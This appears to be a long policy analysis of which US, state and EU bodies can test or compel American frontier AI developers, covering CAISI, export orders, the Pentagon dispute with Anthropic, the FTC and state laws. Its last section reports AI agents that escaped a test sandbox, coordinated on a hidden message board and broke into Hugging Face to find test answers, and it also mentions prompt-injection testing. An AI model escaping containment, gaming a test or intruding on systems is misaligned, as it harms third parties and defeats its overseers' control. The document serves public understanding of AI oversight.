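Clayton's best-known remarks on the subject are about foreign rivals. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal on the eve of the announcement. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries." He argued that being first would better enable the government to address those risks for the American people.

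The remark is about competition and concerns espionage only by implication, since an adversary could catch up by stealing American models. The word "particularly" leaves room for risks that do not come from adversaries, but he did not describe any. His reasoning also applies better to foreign dangers. Having a better model helps the United States if China might use a powerful one against it, but reaching the frontier first also means being the first to face the danger of a model that does not follow its developers' instructions.

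His work since then appears to have focused more on domestic matters than his statements did. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported in mid-October that the force was concentrating on how to use current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. An intelligence chief does not usually deal with what American companies owe the public.

The Justice Department has since set up the Super Intelligence Task Force as a partner to Clayton's force. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's force. Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the memorandum's list of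 targets, which begins with foreign states and transnational criminal groups and also includes individuals and companies that engage in "fraud or other unlawful conduct". According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Blanche said the partnership with Clayton would protect AI from "bad actors at home or abroad".

Blanche's phrase is broader than Clayton's but still assumes a bad actor. Stephen Weiss, who will help lead the task force, came closer to addressing the problem of a model that goes wrong on its own. According to ExecutiveGov, he said the department wanted better regular reporting of AI risks and would push developers to keep their own controls on what their systems do.

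## Which civilian agencies test models with the developers' consent?

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. NIST is not part of the intelligence community, so the rules on US persons in Executive Order 12333 do not bind CAISI's staff. They can examine an American model with no foreign link, and they need the developer's permission only if the model is not yet public.

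The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the office's main work changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still tested frontier models for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The name changed again in autumn 2026 to fit the president's preferred term for AI. The office's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

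No statute establishes CAISI. It relies on NIST's general powers to do research and develop voluntary standards, so a Commerce Secretary could redirect or close it without asking Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that a House committee had taken up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a temporary loan. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

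### The agreements and how a test runs

The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match Trump's AI policy. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation. Transformer's sources said in July that the testing had continued.

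According to CAISI's May announcement, developers give its evaluators access to models before public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, evaluators cannot tell from the refusal whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to withhold it. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to answer.

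The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which evaluators need when the questions or correct answers are secret, as they often are in tests about weapons. Specialists from other departments may take part, and they regularly comment on the work through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes. Its founding members in November 2024 included the NSA, the Energy Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to a copy of CAISI's NIST page, the office is also supposed to work with the intelligence community on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves. Intelligence officers can therefore help test an American model at the invitation of a civilian office, with the company's consent.

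CAISI passes its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. Testers combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents and were able to take over the computer the agent was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

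### What the evaluations covered

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Most were probably of American models, because CAISI referred to them as "such evaluations" right after describing its agreements with developers. It did not break the number down by company or hazard, and it may have evaluated one model several times.

Far fewer reports have been published. Under its first name, the institute published two on American models with its British counterpart, one on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 a month later. The two institutes tested both models on biology, hacking and software development. Since the change of name in 2025, CAISI's best-known reports have been on Chinese models. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites two, from September 2025 and May 2026, both about DeepSeek. They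 include American models as a standard of comparison.

Confidentiality probably explains some of this pattern. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models and publish what they find, whereas American developers give CAISI access to models that their competitors have not seen. The rules on US persons cannot explain the pattern, because they do not apply to CAISI.

CAISI's priorities also focus on other countries. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the office in a presentation by NIST (2026) that listed five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking the competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could include making sure that a model follows instructions, but the list does not mention this. CAISI, a civilian office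 with no foreign mandate, has published mostly about foreign models, much as ODNI did in its 2025 threat assessment. This similarity weakens the argument that intelligence law causes officials to focus abroad.

None of the reports on Claude, o1 or DeepSeek was mainly about whether a model would act against instructions by itself. The first DeepSeek report came closest. Evaluators planted malicious commands in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents built on American models. But those agents abandoned their users' instructions only because the evaluators had set out to mislead them.

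CAISI has since published more relevant guidance, listed on a NIST news page as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Several American agents got out of control during training and evaluation in 2026. Guidance on handling such incidents is useful to developers, but it does not show how likely a particular model is to cause one.

### The halt to public reports

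On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised his article, said the pause was to last while officials put the executive order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction. It came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

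The White House did not deny the report. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", a statement that did not address whether CAISI could publish. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish its research as far as possible.

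Some results can reasonably be kept secret, since a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws could help hackers. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold a summary of what a model can do, especially when developers publish their own safety reports on the same models. The halt also makes CAISI's work hard to judge from outside. Transformer noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have told the companies about other vulnerabilities privately.

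Some officials complained to the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI also seems to have had little say in the June decision to put export controls on Anthropic's models. Transformer reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had been briefed on what the technology could do, and that his office had apparently tested it days before Anthropic took it offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle among more senior officials and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little effect on it.

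### CAISI's position in November 2026

CAISI still operates but has no permanent head. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. His replacement, Fall, resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News.

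The White House has also taken closer control of CAISI. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

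Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that it could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics worried that political appointees might change or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. The halt to public reports makes that worry more serious, because outsiders could not tell whether anyone had altered an unpublished result.

The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That seems true of its evaluations of particular models but not of all its work, given the guidance on incidents. CAISI also worked with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released on 28 October. The questions concern knowledge that could be used for either legitimate or dangerous purposes.

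FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale, not CAISI, then ran about 30 frontier models through the test. The best models answered about 67 percent of the questions correctly. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. A company can therefore still publish results on a test that CAISI helped to design, if it is willing to.

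### The Energy Department and CISA

Testing what AI models reveal about nuclear weapons requires specialists, because much of the information on how to design the weapons is secret by law. An AI developer's staff usually cannot see that information, so they have trouble judging whether a model has revealed something dangerous. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, employs people who can judge this.

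Anthropic said in August 2025 that the nuclear agency had been assessing its Claude models since the previous year. The two had also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests. The classifier protects against misuse by a person but would not detect a model acting on its own.

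Trump rescinded the memorandum in which Biden instructed the Energy Department to test AI models for nuclear risks, but the department can still test a model when its developer agrees, and CAISI can call on the department's experts. It is unclear how much nuclear-risk testing the department has done since then. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, which has national security resources and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which could conflict with CAISI's work because CAISI might have to recommend delaying a profitable product.

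CISA seems to advise on the NSA's benchmarking scheme more than it tests models. It is well suited to advising because it works with the organisations that hackers attack. An NSA specialist might be more impressed by a model that defeats a modern, well-defended network, but a much weaker model could endanger a rural hospital with old software.

Other civilian testing focuses more on quality than danger. In July, NIST launched a separate AI Technology Evaluation to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI.

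### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should control their own models. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign it. Two of the companies that signed, Meta and Nvidia, do not appear in CAISI's May announcement.

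The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.
- An internal team will check that the monitoring and other controls work, and that the company fixes any problems.
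- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the system and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

In the first promise, the companies agreed to keep their models from hacking or getting into other systems "in unintended ways", a hazard largely missing from CAISI's published evaluations. The promise applies even if no criminal or foreign spy is involved, so the auditors should ask whether a model might break into a system that nobody told it to attack.

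The government may not learn the results of the testing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing", the Associated Press reported, but his administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their promises.

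Suppose an auditor discovers that Larkspur AI's model repeatedly tries to get into other companies' networks during training. The auditor would report this to Larkspur's board committee, which would have to make sure the company fixed the problem. The published terms do not require anyone to tell CAISI, the NSA or Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The government would find out only if Larkspur volunteered the information or another rule required disclosure.

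CAISI's agreements give officials more direct evidence, because the government's own evaluators test the model. But those evaluators see only what the developer provides, while an auditor inside the company might also see how a model behaved over months of training. Officials assessing the risk of a runaway model would want both kinds of evidence.

The signatories accepted that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Transformer reported in July that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license independent auditors and require frontier developers to use one, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress, mainly because Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

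## Who can compel an American developer?

No federal body has both a standing duty to assess American models for hazards that involve no adversary and the power to make developers cooperate. CAISI and the NSA test models, but they need the developer's consent to test one before release. The bodies that can issue orders usually act when they suspect a crime or harm to consumers, when technology might go abroad, or when the government is buying something. Congress can ask about almost any danger but is not required to.

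*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the NSA's scheme could not simply be made compulsory, because a president cannot use an executive order to impose new rules, penalties or licences on companies unless a statute already gives him that power. The table lists the main existing powers, with those of two states and the European Commission for comparison.

| Body | Legal basis | What it can demand | Hazards covered | Use on a frontier developer |
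|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, through his departments | Defense Production Act | Information, and priority for government orders | Those tied to national defence | Reporting duty from 2023 until January 2025 |
| Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act | A halt to exports without a licence | Foreign access to sensitive technology | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Defense Department | Two procurement statutes | Removal from its systems and contracts | Sabotage or manipulation of what it buys | Anthropic, since March 2026 |
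| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act | Documents and testimony; changes in conduct through settlements or litigation | Unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Justice Department and FBI | Criminal law | Evidence, through a grand jury or a judge's warrant | Suspected crimes | Apparently no charges over a model's own conduct |
| Congressional committees | Congress's power to legislate | Documents and testimony | Any subject of possible legislation | Google's parent company, over content moderation |
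| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Published safety plans, incident reports and risk summaries | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Duties began 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Severe harm from frontier models | Duties begin 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission | AI Act | Information, access to a model, and restriction or withdrawal | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Power began 2 August 2026 |

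### The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

President Biden came closest to giving the federal government a standing source of information about the hazards of AI systems. In October 2023, he issued Executive Order 14110, which required AI developers to report on their most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. The act also allows the government to demand information from companies.

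The duty applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines this as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model could evade human control without any foreign power or criminal being involved.

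Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Developers had to describe their training plans and say who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of relevant safety tests, including any on whether a model might copy or spread itself. Officials could not use the order to delay a release or run their own tests, so they depended on developers to look for problems.

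The Biden White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement.

A president could try to revive the safety reporting requirement in Biden's order without a new statute. Critics of the order doubted that a law about military production could support general safety reporting, and a new version would face the same objection. The requirement would probably be easier to defend for a model that can attack military networks than for one that only deceives its testers.

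In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he might declare the company essential to national security and use the act to compel it to supply its models without restrictions on their use. He did not carry out the threat, which was about using the models, not checking whether they were safe.

### The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" technology, meaning civilian technology that also has military uses. It can send a single company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that officials have used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

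On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic responded by shutting off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

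Anthropic said the government was worried about reported methods of getting around the models' safeguards, known as "jailbreaking". Just Security reported that the company considered the flaws minor and common to other models.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examines the two legal grounds Lutnick had cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick restricted access for people from every foreign country and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

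Even if the models are controlled technology, letting a foreigner use one may not count as exporting it. Under Commerce's regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable through a website never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

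Commerce's best reply is that distillation might make access to a model almost as good as having the technology. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. This makes Commerce's position look weak, though no court seems to have ruled on the issue. Legion Legaltech raised it in a lawsuit on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

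Commerce restored access in two stages. It first authorised release to specific trusted partners. Then, on 30 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model or to let foreigners use it (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). That sentence contained no conditions. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, or 19 by De Mooy's count.

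The order showed that a civilian department could take an American model off the market almost overnight. Legally, however, it restricted only foreigners, so a developer that could limit its service to Americans could have kept operating. The order also did not give Commerce's staff the right to examine the models, although the department can attach conditions when it grants a licence. Export law would also be an awkward basis for acting against a model whose only danger was that it might malfunction and damage an American power grid.

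Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Just Security pointed out that without such a process, the Commerce Department may have little choice but to issue one-off private orders.

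### The supply chain designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic let the military use Claude on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

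On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decisions on 3 March under two procurement statutes. Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive this designation, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

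The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress did not add the word "foreign", but the Pentagon's instructions from 2012 refer to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made its case for applying the statute to Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during military operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press.

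Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set this designation aside on 27 August, having found little evidence for it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Once a model is running on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth's formal decision, Michael was still negotiating a contract and told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close". Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its speech and given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

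Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk from a supplier before a designation under section 3252, and they do not exempt American suppliers. Hegseth's advisers instead cited a risk analysis from the chief information officer and attached Michael's memorandum.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged its designation under the act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's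 motives did not matter.

Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and that Congress had been thinking of foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

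Henderson has the better argument about the act's purpose, but Katsas can point to the words "any person". Katsas's reading is very broad. National Law Review notes that under it, any software company that can cut off a nonpaying customer could be a supply chain risk.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (2026) defended the Pentagon, arguing that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude in their government work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials, including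 former DNI Avril Haines, warned on 20 October that the appeals court's decision could discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all.

The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

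If the decision stands, the government will be able to act against an American supplier's product without showing any foreign link or hostile motive. It still could not use either statute to inspect a model it was not buying, or to keep such a model from the public. The 2018 act also requires that a person manipulate the product, so it would not easily cover a model that went wrong in a way its developer never intended.

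### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's investigation is the closest any federal body has come to using compulsory powers on this hazard. The commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and can demand documents, written answers and testimony while it investigates. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October, after the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents, it sent both companies subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas seek documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing and privacy material. The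 FTC reportedly also plans to question the companies' top executives.

Each demand runs to more than 50 pages. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, investigators are focusing on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour, such as models taking unauthorised or aggressive actions during testing. This hazard involves no adversary, and the FTC can investigate it without any suspect, foreign or domestic, other than the developer.

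Consumer protection law limits what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can do. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. Selling a chatbot that deletes customers' files might meet that test. The case is less clear when an unreleased model breaks into the systems of a company that is not the developer's customer. To show deception, the FTC needs a misleading statement, such as one about a product's safety, so a developer that admits its model is unreliable may not have deceived anyone.

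The Federal Trade Commission can change a company's conduct through litigation or a settlement. In earlier privacy cases, it made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data. But it usually acts after something has happened, and no law requires it to examine each new frontier model. Its staff are mostly lawyers and economists, so they would probably need outside specialists to judge a model's behaviour.

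FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone. Such liability would give companies a strong reason to contain their tests, even if the government never examined the models.

### Prosecutors and Congress

Criminal investigators have stronger tools than the FTC but must suspect a crime to use them. A grand jury can subpoena a developer's records and staff, and a judge can issue a search warrant. The main federal computer crime law generally covers people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent breaks into a computer and nobody at the company intended it, prosecutors may struggle to find a person with the necessary state of mind. They would have a better case against executives who knew that an agent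 was attacking other people's computers and let it continue.

Congressional committees can investigate the widest range of subjects. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on anything that Congress might legislate about, including models that escape their developers' control. It can hear evidence in private if it contains trade secrets or classified information. The House Judiciary Committee has already subpoenaed Alphabet, Google's parent company, though for documents about content moderation.

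A congressional committee's demands are slow to enforce. If a company refuses to comply, the full House or Senate may have to ask prosecutors or a court to act, and the dispute can continue after the model is no longer in use. A committee also cannot order a company to change or withdraw a product. Its members have few technical staff and no duty to review models regularly, so they tend to focus on whatever is in the news.

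### State laws

California requires more regular reporting than any federal body does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

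Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Neither has to involve a hostile actor. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

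The law requires developers to give California information, but it doesn't let the state test a model or stop its release. The threshold for reporting is also high. A developer might not have to report an agent that broke into a company's network without hurting anyone, unless the agent had deceived the developer or come close to causing a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar purpose and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

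State officials can also use older laws. Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly violating consumer protection law. Such a suit can force a company to disclose evidence to the states, but only on the matters in dispute.

### The European Commission's power to test

The European Union has the compulsory testing power that the United States lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, including American models offered in the EU. Its AI Office can demand documents. If it still cannot tell whether a provider is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate "systemic risks", particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel.

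The European Commission can require access to a model to evaluate it, through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU's code of practice for these models lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation.

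The European Commission could require Anthropic or OpenAI to open a model to testing for unintended behaviour, which no American official can clearly do today. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, and its power depends on the model being on the EU market. It would find it much harder to reach a model that an American company was still training or used only internally. Many of the dangers of an unreliable agent arise before it has any customers.

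### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering two bills that would fill part of the gap. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require disclosures, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to De Mooy. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Neither had become law when she wrote in August 2026, and the first had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

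The incident bill would inform Congress of incidents sooner, but it would not require anyone to look for faults before an incident. The larger bill would do more to find such faults, because it would require auditors to examine developers' work even if nothing had gone wrong. It would also override many state AI laws, so its effect would depend partly on whether its reporting duties were at least as strong as California's.

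## Who examined the 2026 break-ins by American AI agents?

The companies whose agents caused the break-ins did most of the examining, with help from outside specialists they had chosen. The FBI received a complaint about the most serious case but has not said whether it investigated.

That case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

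### An intruder nobody could name

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not who was running it. The agents might have used an open-weight model or a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, so the attacker could have been in almost any country. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that he had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. But a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang abroad was still a reasonable possibility.

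Intelligence agencies had good reason to look while that possibility was open. The NSA could have checked whether foreign hackers it was already monitoring had discussed the attack. The FBI could have treated the case as both an ordinary crime and possible espionage.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced the next day that its own models were responsible.

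Intelligence agencies then lost their main reason to be involved, because the intruder was software run by a US company and was not acting for a foreign power. An agency that had lawfully begun looking for a foreign hacker could have kept what it had found, if its procedures allowed, and passed any evidence of a crime to the FBI. But it could not have gone on to collect private information about OpenAI as foreign intelligence.

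Some questions about foreign threats remained. The agents had posted some of their results on public websites, where foreign spies could have copied them. OpenAI predicted in its technical report that hostile groups would build similar teams of agents, and called attacks by them a credible near-term threat.

### Investigators chosen by OpenAI

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the behaviour of AI systems, to examine what the agents did. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. About 1,200 agents found a secret message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

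OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that they could examine events between 7 and 13 July, but Mission Local gave the starting date as 26 June. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report explains much more about the agents than about the people responsible for monitoring them.

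OpenAI's report partly fills that gap. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff linked it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. The company made some repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as describing several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

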